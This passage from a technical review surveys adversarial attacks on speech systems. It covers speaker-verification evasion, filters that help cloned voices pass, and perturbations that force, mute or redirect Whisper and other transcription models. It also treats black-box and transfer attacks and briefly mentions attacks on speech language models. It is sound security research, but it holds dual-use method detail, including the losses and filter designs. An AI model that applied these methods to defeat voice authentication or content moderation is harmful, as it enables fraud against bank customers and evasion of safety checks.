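Surprisingly, after playback, an attacker with full access to RawNet did much worse than one who had never seen it. Wang and colleagues point out that RawNet learns its features directly from the waveform, while the other three models use MFCCs, which they consider more robust to the distortions of a room. A perturbation computed on RawNet may therefore depend on fine detail that a loudspeaker destroys, while one that has to fool three MFCC models can't depend on that detail. The attack also stops as soon as it has fooled every model it was computed on, so it may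 go further when it has to fool three.

The attack in the last column also uses a neural network that predicts how a clip will sound after playback on particular devices. The attack starts from this prediction and continues until the predicted recording of the altered clip passes the threshold. This doubled the success rate on RawNet. Some of the gain could come from the stricter stopping rule rather than from accurate simulation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

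The conditions favoured the attacker, because a soundproof studio has no background noise and 30 centimetres is very close. FakeBob's playback success on the i-vector system fell from 100% at one metre to 70% at two metres and 10% at eight. The attacker in the 2025 study also computed each perturbation against the same enrolment clip the model used for its decision, which QFA2SR's results suggest is an advantage.

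Wang and colleagues also used the dataset to test a detector. They trained it only on genuine speech so that it would flag anything unusual rather than learn the signs of particular attacks. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for an earlier method that cleans the recording and checks whether the speaker score changes. At the equal-error threshold, it missed 11% of adversarial clips and wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine audiobook clips and 19.9% of genuine YouTube clips, even though its training had included other YouTube speech to help it adapt. A bank that used it on calls of similar quality would treat about one in five genuine customers as attackers. The tests did not include adaptive attacks, which try to fool the detector and the speaker model together.

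### Filters for cloned voices

A service can add a detector for synthetic speech to guard against cloned voices. A clone then has to pass two models, one that checks whose voice it is and one that checks whether a person produced it. Attackers can combine cloning with adversarial methods by running the clone through a filter computed to fool one of these models.

*Malafide* (2023) describes a filter aimed at the detector. Each sample of the output is a weighted sum of recent samples of the clone:

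y_n = h_0 · x_n + h_1 · x_(n−1) + … + h_256 · x_(n−256)

The attacker optimises the filter's 257 weights for a cloning system and can then apply the filter to any clip from that system, of any length. When the attacker had access to the detector, the filter raised the equal error rate of the combined system (speaker model and detector together) to 11.2% for one detector and 7.0% for another. The rate reached only 1.6% with a third detector, built on a large pre-trained speech model, and filters computed on other detectors didn't work against this one at all. Longer filters distorted the speech so much that the clone no longer passed the speaker check.

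*Malacopula* (2024) targets the speaker check instead. Its filter is nonlinear, so it can add frequencies that the clone lacks, whereas Malafide's can only strengthen, weaken or delay those already there. The attacker tunes the filter to one victim and one cloning method, but like Malafide's, it works on any sentence.

The fifth edition of ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech, included both the Malafide and Malacopula filters. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers built the test. Contributors cloned the voices of volunteers who had read audiobooks, tried the clones on surrogate speaker models and detectors, and used the results to tune their cloning systems. Of the sixteen types of fake speech in the final test, three had a Malafide filter, three had a Malacopula filter and one had both.

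The organisers' own speaker model had an equal error rate of 5% when impostors used their own voices, and a much higher one when they used cloned voices, with or without a filter. Malacopula filtering made the least effective cloning method more of a threat, but most clones worked well without it.

In the competition's results, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, report that many of the 53 teams' systems performed well but that performance fell on adversarially filtered fakes and on speech compressed by neural networks. Individual systems had different weaknesses:

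- *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), an entry in the competition, had error rates of about 5% on all four Malacopula-filtered fakes, higher than on the other types.
- *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an overall error rate of 3.6%. Its error was 5.0% on one Malacopula-filtered fake but 7.7% on plain clones from a freely available system called YourTTS.
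- *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports near-perfect results on every type of fake. Its detector mostly failed by flagging genuine speech that had gone through heavy compression.

Adversarial filtering was a problem for many detectors, but not always the largest one. An unfiltered voice clone from a system the detector handles badly can be more dangerous than a filtered clone from another system. For a telephone bank, false alarms on compressed speech may matter as much as either kind of clone, because every call is compressed.

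### Why cloning is often easier

Impersonating a speaker by voice cloning or adversarial perturbation requires recordings of the victim, and even QFA2SR needs a few. Cloning otherwise requires less, since the attacker doesn't need surrogate models of the target system or queries to it. The attacker can try the same clone at several banks and use it to produce any phrase the system requires. A perturbation often depends on small details that a room or telephone line can remove, while a clone conveys the victim's voice through the same broad features as real speech. Unlike an adversarial recording, a clone can also fool a clerk who knows the customer's voice.

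*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* reviews 86 studies and reaches the same conclusion. It reports that perturbations are effective when the attacker has full access to the model, but often fail when played over the air. Cloned voices, according to the survey, are easy to produce in quantity and work without any access to the model. The survey also reports that the amount of speech needed for a convincing clone has fallen from hours to seconds.

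One direct comparison favours perturbations over voice cloning. In the QFA2SR experiments, adversarial recordings passed Azure's verification 62% of the time and Jingdong's 66%, while cloned voices passed 10% and 40% of the time. However, the cloning toolkit was already old in 2023, and its output lacked the victim's rhythm and intonation. Only 39% of answers in the listening test said that a clone and the victim were the same person. The comparison shows that a good perturbation can outperform a poor clone, but it can't be used to judge current cloning systems.

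Perturbations still have two advantages. They start from genuine human speech, so they may contain no signs of synthesis for a detector to pick up. They are also better suited to some kinds of evasion. A voice changer is enough for someone who only wants to be unrecognisable, but someone who wants to stay recognisable to friends and not to software would need a perturbation.

### What a voice login protects

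How much an attacker gains depends on what the voice check unlocks. Wells Fargo asks for other proof besides the voice, so even a perfect imitation isn't enough there. Chen and colleagues (2023) cite a Citi announcement and a TD Bank help page about authenticating telephone customers by voiceprint. The TMall Genie and Amazon's speakers use voice checks to guard purchases. Assistants can also rely on them to determine whose personal information to use.

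These uses expose the system to different attacks. A caller to a telephone banking service can feed a prepared audio file directly into the call, whereas an attack on a smart speaker needs a loudspeaker in the room. Most of the high success rates above were measured in the easiest setting, where the system accepts uploaded files.

Most reports of real losses involve fraud against people. In 2019 a cloned voice persuaded an executive to transfer €220,000, and in 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after an employee believed a video call with fake colleagues. The survey presents both thefts as evidence that attacks on voice authentication have moved from the laboratory into use, but neither shows that criminals have defeated a speaker model, whether with a cloned voice or a perturbation.

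## Transcription of free speech

A transcription system has to produce text of any length, whereas a speaker model only outputs a score. How the system generates the text determines which parts an attacker can control and how difficult it is to control them.

### Two ways to turn sound into text

DeepSpeech, the system in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Its network processes 50 frames a second and, for each frame, gives a probability to each character and to a blank. An alignment is a sequence with one symbol per frame. CTC turns it into text by merging identical neighbours and then deleting the blanks. If "–" is the blank, the alignment "aab––b" becomes "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's from merging.

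Many alignments give the same text, so CTC adds up their probabilities:

P(text) = Σ p_1(π_1) · p_2(π_2) · … · p_N(π_N), summed over every alignment π that reduces to the text

Suppose a sound has two frames, and each gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4:

| Alignment | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.36 | a |
| a – | 0.24 | a |
| – a | 0.24 | a |
| – – | 0.16 | nothing |

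The text "a" therefore has a probability of 0.84.

If the numbers are swapped, so that "a" has 0.4 and the blank 0.6 in each frame, the most likely alignment is two blanks, at 0.36, but the three alignments for "a" add up to 0.64. A greedy decoder takes the top symbol in each frame and so outputs nothing, while a decoder that sums over alignments outputs "a". This difference helps explain why the quieter perturbations that Carlini and Wagner computed for greedy decoding often missed the exact target under beam search.

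Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the sound into a list of vectors. The decoder then generates tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another, and the probability of a text is a product:

P(text) = P(y_1 | sound) · P(y_2 | y_1, sound) · P(y_3 | y_1, y_2, sound) · …

Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can change everything that follows. Whisper's decoder also uses control tokens. It receives one for the language and one for the task, transcription or translation into English, before the text begins. It stops when it generates an end-of-text token. A CTC system can't output more characters than there are frames, but a decoder like Whisper's can keep generating text long after the speech has ended.

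Kaldi, the toolkit that Schönherr and colleagues attacked, has an older hybrid design. Its network estimates which speech sound is in each frame, and a separate search through pronunciations and word sequences finds the text.

### Forcing a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. DeepSpeech transcribed every altered recording exactly as its target.

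The search combines the CTC loss with both the size penalty and the hard limit described earlier. Each time it finds a solution, it lowers the limit, until it can't find a quieter one. The average peak level was the −31 dB given earlier, but 95% of the perturbations fell between −15 and −45 dB. The perturbation's peak is 18% of the speech's peak at −15 dB, which is not well hidden, and about 0.5% at −45 dB.

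They also tested how much text a recording can carry. DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, or 50 a second, and they reached that maximum with an average perturbation of −18 dB. The attack also worked on classical music with no speech in it, with a perturbation of −20 dB.

These perturbations are fragile. Random noise too faint to change the transcript of ordinary audio was enough to remove the attacker's sentence. Carlini and Wagner could make the attack withstand such noise by including it in the optimisation, but this made the perturbation about 10 dB louder, or three times the amplitude. Withstanding MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 dB, or nearly six times the amplitude.

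### Hiding the change from listeners

The masking thresholds described earlier control where in the spectrum a perturbation goes. Schönherr and colleagues also considered when each speech sound of the target should occur. Some stretches of the original recording suit a given sound better than others, so instead of dividing the recording equally among the sounds, they used forced alignment, a standard tool for matching a known text to a recording, to find the best place for each one.

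With a tolerance of 20 dB above the thresholds, this cut the word error rate against the attacker's sentence from 64% to 36% and the measure of audible noise from 7.0 to 5.5 dB. The attacker's sentence still has to fit in the recording. Errors were lowest at four or fewer speech sounds per second, so a ten-second clip can comfortably hold about 40.

Those error rates come from 500 optimisation steps, which took less than two minutes for a ten-second clip on a six-core desktop processor. In another test, Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps and paired recordings with random target texts short enough to fit them. With a tolerance of 40 dB, 98 of 100 attacks on speech produced the exact target. No setting had more than nine failures, even with no tolerance, so strict thresholds mainly slow the search rather than prevent it from succeeding. Even with no tolerance, some of the perturbation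 rises above the thresholds, because a change at one frequency leaks into neighbouring frequencies.

Twenty-two people typed what they heard in original and altered recordings, using headphones in a soundproof chamber. Their word error rates were 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions. None of them recognised any speech when they heard the perturbation alone. Listeners therefore understood the original speech as well as before and could not make out the hidden sentence, but they could still have noticed noise.

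A separate test of sound quality suggests that listeners would notice the alterations, at least with the original for comparison. The 27 listeners whose ratings counted gave the untouched recordings close to 100 out of 100 and usually rated the altered ones lower. Perturbations made without masking thresholds scored worst. Altered versions of a birdsong recording scored best, often above 80.

Qin and colleagues made a less audible attack on Lingvo, an encoder-decoder system. They chose target sentences about as long as the originals, because turning ten words into twenty would be much harder. The attack worked every time, although Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings entirely correctly. A recording optimised for a model can fit the patterns it detects better than real speech does.

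In a third listening test, they asked people whether two recordings were identical. Listeners said yes for 85% of pairs that were identical and 76% of pairs with one clean and one masked recording. For Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, the figure was 24%. These are still reference attacks. For example, *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), a paper on defending transcription systems, describes Carlini and Wagner's method and its psychoacoustic extension.

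### Chosen sentences on newer models

An attack that always works on one model may work less reliably on another. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested Carlini and Wagner's attack on seven models, using 100 audiobook recordings for each.

| Model | Chosen sentence produced | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB |
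| LSTM, CTC | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 100% | 40 dB |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large, CTC | 100% | 32 dB |

The two LSTM models share an encoder, and so do the two Transformers. In both pairs, attacking the version with a decoder required a louder perturbation. Olivier and Raj suspect that the extra depth makes gradients less useful to the attacker. If so, a better search for perturbations might remove the decoder's advantage.

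*There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022), by the same researchers, attacks Whisper. They found that the standard attack had trouble because the first token was particularly hard to change. Doubling that token's weight in the loss made the attack work much better. The target was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and they tried it on 17 recordings per model. The table gives their results for the multilingual models, along with the word error rates from attacks meant only to make the transcript wrong.

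| Whisper model | Error, clean | Error, white noise at 0 dB | Error, untargeted attack at 40 dB | Chosen sentence produced | Average ratio for chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
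| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

An attacker with full access can therefore make Whisper produce a chosen sentence from most recordings, though less reliably than with DeepSpeech or Lingvo. The larger models needed louder perturbations. With only 17 recordings, a single failure changes the success rate by six percentage points, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. According to the paper, only perturbations above 30 dB counted as successes, which doesn't fit the averages for the two largest models.

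### Making the transcript wrong

The table also shows that a computed perturbation does much more damage than random noise. For every model in the table, an untargeted attack at 40 dB caused more errors than white noise with as much energy as the speech, even though the perturbation had a ten-thousandth of that energy.

Whisper's training on roughly 680,000 hours of varied speech made it more robust to random noise but not to computed perturbations. Olivier and Raj compared Whisper small with a Transformer trained only on audiobooks. White noise at 0 dB produced a word error rate of 52% in Whisper and 89% in the audiobook model. Computed perturbations at 35 dB produced nearly equal rates, 75% in Whisper and 76% in the audiobook model.

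Disrupting a transcript without gradients is harder. In *Recent improvements of ASR models*, a genetic algorithm like the one that always fooled the command classifier raised the word error rate by only about 8 to 20 percentage points, even at 20 dB.

The two designs also fail differently. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which studies attacks carried from public models to fine-tuned ones, found that Whisper's errors were mostly added words. Once the perturbation has made the audio less informative, the decoder relies on its own earlier output and may repeat itself or produce fluent text on another subject, which a reader cannot tell is wrong from the transcript alone. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late was transcribed as a credit for volunteer subtitlers and a thank-you for watching.

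CTC models mostly replaced or dropped words, because each error stays close to the frames that caused it. They can still exceed a 100% error rate by breaking one word into several fragments, each counted as an added word.

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives an example in which Whisper large transcribes a ten-word sentence about someone roaming around a park and wanting to go home. Random noise changed only "roaming" to "blooming", an error rate of 10%. Under the paper's strongest attack, Whisper output text about the Olympics and a free world, then repeated "have fun watching people?" three times, an error rate of 250%.

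Some recent attacks alter speech without adding a perturbation to the waveform. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes the features that a pre-trained speech model extracts, then rebuilds the sound with a neural vocoder. The rebuilt audio caused substantial errors in Whisper, while people transcribed it with a word error rate of 5.47%. The speech therefore stayed intelligible, though a rebuilt voice may still sound unlike the original.

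### One token that changes everything

Whisper's control tokens are easier to attack than the words it transcribes. Unless the language is specified, a multilingual Whisper model classifies it before transcribing. Olivier and Raj made Whisper medium detect the wrong language with perturbations at 45 dB and only 30 steps of projected gradient descent. On Armenian and Lithuanian speech, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true and false languages. A single universal perturbation for all recordings, at about 40 dB, still raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points. An operator who knows which language will be spoken can prevent this attack by setting the language in advance.

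The end-of-text token offers a way to silence the model. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound that makes Whisper generate this token first, so that the transcript is empty. They play the sound before the speech instead of adding it on top. If a is the added sound and x_j is a training recording, they maximise

Σ log P(first token is end-of-text | a followed by x_j), summed over all recordings j

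with gradient steps that keep every sample of a below 2% of full volume. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds and, judging by its spectrum, would resemble static.

A separate adversarial sound was computed for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. On nearly 3,000 new recordings, each sound made its model return an empty transcript at least 97.8% of the time. The average transcript fell from about 18 words to less than one, while a random sound of the same kind had no effect. Most failures were on long recordings, where the attack still shortened the transcript considerably, mostly by deleting words rather than changing them.

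The sounds worked on other kinds of English speech, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts, at least 92% of the time. They were much less reliable when Whisper was set to translate. On French speech, the success rate was 99.9% for the tiny model but only 10.5% for medium. A sound computed for one Whisper model was unlikely to silence another unless the attacker had trained it on both.

This attack could hide hateful speech from automatic moderation or keep private speech out of automatic transcripts. However, an empty transcript is easy to notice when the recording obviously contains speech. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies partial suppression and reports that, for smaller models, a less audible sound than the original settings allowed is enough.

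In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used the same approach to make Whisper medium translate when its task token was set to transcribe. They maximised the probability of the English translation that Whisper produces in translation mode. They measured how much of the output was English using software that estimates the probability of each language.

| Sound played before French speech | Length | Largest sample allowed | Average probability of English |
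|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% |
| Weak | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% |
| Medium | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% |
| Strong | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% |

On the usual scale, where full volume is 1, a limit of 2.0 has no effect. The most successful version may therefore be five seconds of very loud noise that everyone in the room would notice. The weak version, which has the same limits as the muting sound, is a fairer measure of how well a discreet attack works.

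Under the attack, almost every French recording came out either entirely in English or entirely in French, and a stronger sound only increased the share in English. The strong attack's translations from French were about as good as Whisper's normal ones. For German and Russian, the strong attack produced English about 95% of the time, but the translations were clearly worse.

Newer language models that accept speech directly have similar weaknesses. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports success rates above 95% for sounds that silence such a model or make it perform a different task from the one in its written instruction. Some of the sounds suppressed the output only for speakers of a particular gender or language.

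### Disrupting speech as it happens

A sound played beforehand can be chosen without knowing what will be said, but a perturbation tailored to live speech has to be ready before the words are spoken. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) trained a network to predict, from the sound so far, the perturbation that would work best a moment later. On DeepSpeech, this method raised the word error rate to 3.9 times what the paper's baselines achieved.

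Xie and colleagues added a prediction of the words. Their attack, Semantic Gambit, works in four steps:

1. Record between one and four seconds of clean speech.
2. Transcribe it with the model under attack.
3. Give the transcript to Llama 3 8B, a language model, which predicts up to 15 further tokens.
4. Feed the recorded sound, the transcript and the prediction into a generator network, which produces three seconds of perturbation in a single pass.

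The generator was trained on about 28,500 audiobook recordings to maximise the CTC loss for the correct transcript. The target was Wav2Vec 2.0 large, a CTC model, and every perturbation was held to a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

The word error rate rose from 2.05% to 35.63% with one second of speech and no delay before the perturbation began. Xie and colleagues rebuilt Chiquier and colleagues' method for the same model and noise limit, and it reached an error rate of 12.23%. White noise at the same level had almost no effect.

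An error rate of 35.63% is high for a perturbation that covers only three seconds. In a ten-second recording with evenly spaced words, getting every word in that window wrong would give an error rate of about 30%. The median error rate was 93.3% for recordings of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones.

The headline figure understates how much the delay matters. The whole process took an average of 663 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card, and never less than 564. Nearly all of that time was spent running the language model. This system therefore cannot achieve a delay of zero, and even the half-second setting is slightly too short, so the one-second setting is the realistic one. The table below compares word error rates for the two extremes, and the last column averages over all four lengths of recorded speech.

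| Method | One second recorded, no delay | One second recorded, one-second delay | All lengths, one-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | 35.6% | 18.9% | 17.0% |
| Same generator, sound only | 15.2% | 14.5% | 14.2% |
| Chiquier and colleagues' method, rebuilt | 12.2% | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| One universal perturbation | 17.4% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Generator given the actual words | 23.5% | 21.4% | 18.1% |
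| Projected gradient descent on the whole recording | 17.0% | 14.6% | 12.8% |

Semantic Gambit still outperforms the earlier live method at a realistic delay, but the error rate it causes is about half the headline figure. The "threefold" improvement also depends on how well the rebuilt version of the earlier method represents the original. With two seconds of speech and no delay, the rebuilt version produced an error rate of 2.16%, barely above the rate for clean audio, so it may not have adapted well to the new target.

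A universal perturbation is a stricter baseline because it needs no microphone, language model or fast graphics card. With one second of speech and a one-second delay, Semantic Gambit outperformed it by less than two percentage points.

### A weak offline baseline

Semantic Gambit also beat projected gradient descent in 11 of the 12 combinations of speech length and delay, even though projected gradient descent could use the entire recording, its correct transcript and the model's gradients. Xie and colleagues conclude that the language model's predictions make up for the sound the live attacker hasn't received. A simpler explanation is that their gradient descent stopped well short of the best perturbation.

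The universal perturbation described earlier beat gradient descent in some cases, so gradient descent isn't an upper limit on what an offline attacker can do. The same reasoning applies to Semantic Gambit, which such an attacker could also run.

The generator that received only sound, with no prediction of the coming words, also beat gradient descent in eight of the 12 settings. Gradient descent may have done worse partly because Xie and colleagues ran it for only 40 steps, whereas Olivier and Raj used 100 in one paper and 200 in the other. The loss may also be part of the problem. The probability of a text is calculated by multiplying probabilities, so making one character extremely unlikely can greatly raise the loss while spoiling only one word.

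A result in *Recent improvements of ASR models* suggests the same. Perturbations computed on a smaller Wav2Vec 2.0 model raised the large version's word error rate to 46% at 25 dB. They covered whole recordings, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Xie and colleagues'. The same damage confined to three seconds of a ten-second recording would give a rate of about 14%, close to what Xie and colleagues achieved with gradient descent. But they had the gradients of the model they were attacking and were allowed about three times as much energy, so their attack should have done much better.

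Correct predictions also probably don't explain the live attack's success. In nine of the 12 settings, the generator did worse when Xie and colleagues gave it the words the speaker actually went on to say than when it used the language model's guesses. They acknowledge that the prediction doesn't have to match the speech to give an advantage. The text does seem to help, though it is unclear how. Three other generator designs that used it reached 22 to 28% in the headline setting, compared with 15% for sound alone.

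Some of the main result may be due to chance in training. Xie and colleagues trained a separate generator for each setting, using one fixed random seed. The sound-only generator's error rate rose from 15.2% to 19.6% when they added half a second of delay, although a delay gives the attacker no new information. Their confidence intervals describe variation between test recordings, not between training runs. Repeating the training with several seeds would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

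All these tests added the perturbation directly to an audio file, without playing it through a loudspeaker in a room. The perturbations barely affected Whisper small, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. The experiment gives good evidence that attackers can disrupt live CTC transcription, but not that predicting the next words makes them more powerful than an attacker who has the whole recording.

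### Why a chosen sentence costs more

On Whisper medium, Olivier and Raj needed about two minutes on one graphics card to disrupt a typical recording and about 25 minutes to force a chosen sentence. The targeted attacks also needed louder perturbations. On Whisper large, an untargeted attack at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB made the model get a third of the words wrong, while successful targeted attacks averaged 26.6 dB, which is about 22 times the perturbation energy.

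Disrupting a transcript is easier than forcing a chosen sentence because almost any change in the output counts as success. The attacker can push the model wherever it is least certain, and in an encoder-decoder model one early mistake may spoil the rest of the transcript without further effort. To force a chosen sentence, the attacker must make every target token score higher than all alternatives, even where the sound strongly supports another word. The loss must include the difficult tokens, and a single wrong token makes the attack fail.

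The difficulty of an attack depends more on how many tokens the attacker must control than on whether the attack is targeted. Silencing Whisper is a targeted attack, since only an empty transcript counts as success, yet one short sound works on nearly any English recording. The attacker has to control only the first token, after which the model stops. Changing the detected language is similar, because one wrong decision affects everything that follows. Producing a specific sentence is harder because the attacker must control many tokens.

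Computing time matters less than the other requirements. The attacker needs the model's gradients and the finished recording, and must deliver the altered audio almost unchanged. Noise that corrupts one word defeats an attack meant to produce a specific sentence, but it does not repair the transcript if the attacker only wants to disrupt it.

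## Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

Most attacks that force a transcription system to output a chosen sentence rely on the model's gradients, which the owners of commercial systems don't release. An attacker without the gradients can instead send the system many sounds and learn from its outputs, alter the sound in ways that exploit feature extraction, or compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target.

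### Learning from the system's answers

Querying works best when the system returns numbers, such as the word probabilities that guided the genetic algorithm or the speaker scores that guided FakeBob. A transcription service may return only text, which gives the attacker much less information.

Abdullah and colleagues report that estimating a speech system's gradients takes hundreds of thousands of queries for a single recording. By 2020, nobody had used gradient estimation to make a system output a whole chosen sentence without at least seeing the system's probabilities.

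*Devil's Whisper* (2020) used queries to train a small surrogate model that imitated a commercial service. Perturbations computed on the surrogate alone rarely transferred to the service, but they transferred more often when the surrogate was combined with a large open-source transcription system. Abdullah and colleagues list the attack as taking 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours. It needs only the service's text output, and it also worked when the audio was played through a loudspeaker.

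Yuxuan Chen, who led that work, also led the 2021 survey. For the survey, Chen and colleagues reused the code to hide "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house" in audio, and both Google's and Microsoft's transcription services recognised the phrases. Each attack took only 100 optimisation steps. They don't report how often such attempts fail, so the two examples show that the method can work but not how reliable it is.

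### Exploiting feature extraction

Signal-processing attacks need few or no queries, because most systems extract similar features. For example, an attacker can reverse the audio within each 20-millisecond frame of a command. This changes the phase of every frequency in the frame but not its magnitude, so features that keep only magnitudes hardly change, while a listener hears something much less like speech. In practice, the features don't match exactly, because frames overlap and the system may cut the sound at different points.

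*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) used signal processing to turn commands into noise that twelve systems still recognised. The attack needed about ten queries and a few seconds per command.

Abdullah and different coauthors also developed Kenansville, the untargeted attack that worked over a telephone line. It splits speech into its frequencies, discards the weakest ones and turns the rest back into sound. Olivier and Raj explain that this changes little for a listener, while transcription models tend to rely more on high frequencies than people do. The perturbation is whatever the attacker removed, so if the discarded frequencies held 1% of the energy, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 dB.

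The attacker needs queries only to find out how much to discard, and Abdullah and colleagues put the number at 15. If each query halves the range of possible cut-off points, 15 queries narrow it to 1/32,768 of its original size.

| Attack | Result | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like commands (2019) | A chosen command | 10 | Seconds |
| Kenansville | Any wrong text | 15 | Seconds |
| *Devil's Whisper* | A chosen command in clean-sounding audio | 1,500 | 4.6 hours |
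| Gradient estimation | A chosen word | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |

The Kenansville attack did much worse than in its original tests when Olivier and Raj tried it on seven models with clean audiobook speech. Above 20 dB it barely raised the word error rate, and below that the distortion was easy to hear. They note that the original tests measured distortion differently and used poorer recordings, so the attack may work best on speech that a model already transcribes poorly. Telephone calls would fit that description better than audiobooks.

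No signal-processing attack in the 2020 survey could hide a chosen command in normal-sounding audio. An attacker who wants to do this without sending the target many queries has to rely on transfer from another model.

### The dispute over transfer

Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained nine DeepSpeech models on the same audiobook recordings, varying only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. They picked 98 clips that all nine transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make one model output phrases such as "open the door".

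This produced 17,243 recordings that worked on the model they were made for. None produced the chosen phrase on any other model, even among that model's ten most likely transcripts. Using the same seed for every model made no difference. Graphics cards don't always perform calculations in the same order, and Abdullah and colleagues concluded that this alone was enough to make the trained models differ.

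They then switched to projected gradient descent, which can run until the surrogate assigns very high confidence to the wrong answer. They collected nearly 240,000 recordings with a confidence above 0.9, but again none transferred.

Some perturbations transferred to other models when the target transcription was much easier to produce. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", the model's second choice might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When the attacker aimed for the second choice, 6.5% of the quieter perturbations and 40% of the louder ones worked on other models. For the third choice, the figures fell to 3% and 31%.

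The experiment has two limits. The 17,243 recordings came from at most 1,078 combinations of clip and phrase, so many were versions of the same attack. The result also applies only to targeted attacks, because a recording counted as a success only if it produced the attacker's exact phrase. Another model may still have transcribed many of the recordings wrongly.

Chen and colleagues replied in their 2021 survey that the perturbations had overfitted to DeepSpeech. They started from the same attack but added a noise model from research on playing attacks through loudspeakers, and they kept the perturbation between 200 and 4,000 Hz. For each of ten everyday commands, they altered a two-second clip of a song for 1,500 steps and saved a version every ten steps. Five of the commands transferred at least partly:

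| Command | Versions that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also worked on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also worked on Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

The reported results for the other five commands are only fragments, such as "to my home" for "navigate to my home". The versions of each command came from a single run and probably resembled one another, so five successful commands out of ten is a better measure of the result than the hundreds of individual successes.

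The test was also more lenient, because a version succeeded if the command appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or Microsoft's five. That leniency can't explain the whole disagreement, since Abdullah and colleagues had also checked the top ten and found nothing. The perturbations were loud, with signal-to-noise ratios between about 4 and 12 dB.

The two sets of results are compatible. Standard attacks failed to transfer even between nearly identical models, while a loud perturbation designed to survive distortion sometimes transferred to an unrelated one. But the Microsoft results count against Abdullah and colleagues' conclusion that some inherent property of speech recognition makes transfer difficult. The "turn off the light" attack worked on Microsoft's service but never on the next version of DeepSpeech, so similarity between two models doesn't reliably predict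 whether an attack will transfer.

Chen and colleagues suggest that timing also affects whether an attack works on other models. A CTC model can output "weather" from many alignments, so an attack may produce a "weather" that lasts twice as long as it would in normal speech, and another model may not recognise it. Two-second clips gave the best results, and the timing of "weather" in them was closer to that of synthetic speech than in four-second clips.

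### The same limit for three tasks

Both sides in this dispute were trying to force a chosen phrase. Deng and colleagues instead measured how well untargeted attacks transfer in command classification, speaker verification and transcription. For each task, they computed perturbations on one surrogate model and tested them on two other models with different designs. Each attack had 30 steps and could change each sample by at most 3% of full scale.

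They also tried to improve transfer by shuffling the sound. They first showed that models depend heavily on very short stretches of sound. When they cut each speech sound into three pieces and shuffled them, Wav2Vec 2.0 still got about 80% of words right, although they describe the shuffled speech as unintelligible to people. A perturbation that depends on the exact order of these pieces may therefore be fitted to one recording or model.

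Their attack adds gradients from shuffled copies to the usual gradient:

g = ∇L(x + δ) + w · Σ ∇L(shuffle_m(x + δ)), summed over m = 1, …, M

With M = 3 and w = 1/3, each step uses the original order and three random shuffles, so it requires four gradient computations instead of one. A change to the sound has to help in several of these orders to have much influence on g.

The table compares the basic iterative attack, which is closely related to projected gradient descent, with the shuffled version. The last two columns give results for the two unseen models.

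| Task and measure | No attack, unseen models | Basic attack, surrogate | Basic attack, unseen models | Shuffled attack, unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands: share misclassified | 13.7%, 0.3% | 100% | 43.0%, 50.3% | 56.1%, 58.6% |
| Transcription: word error rate | 2.0%, 2.9% | 143.8% | 12.4%, 15.8% | 24.5%, 26.3% |
| Speakers: similarity to the original | 1, 1 | 0.05 | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.59, 0.61 |

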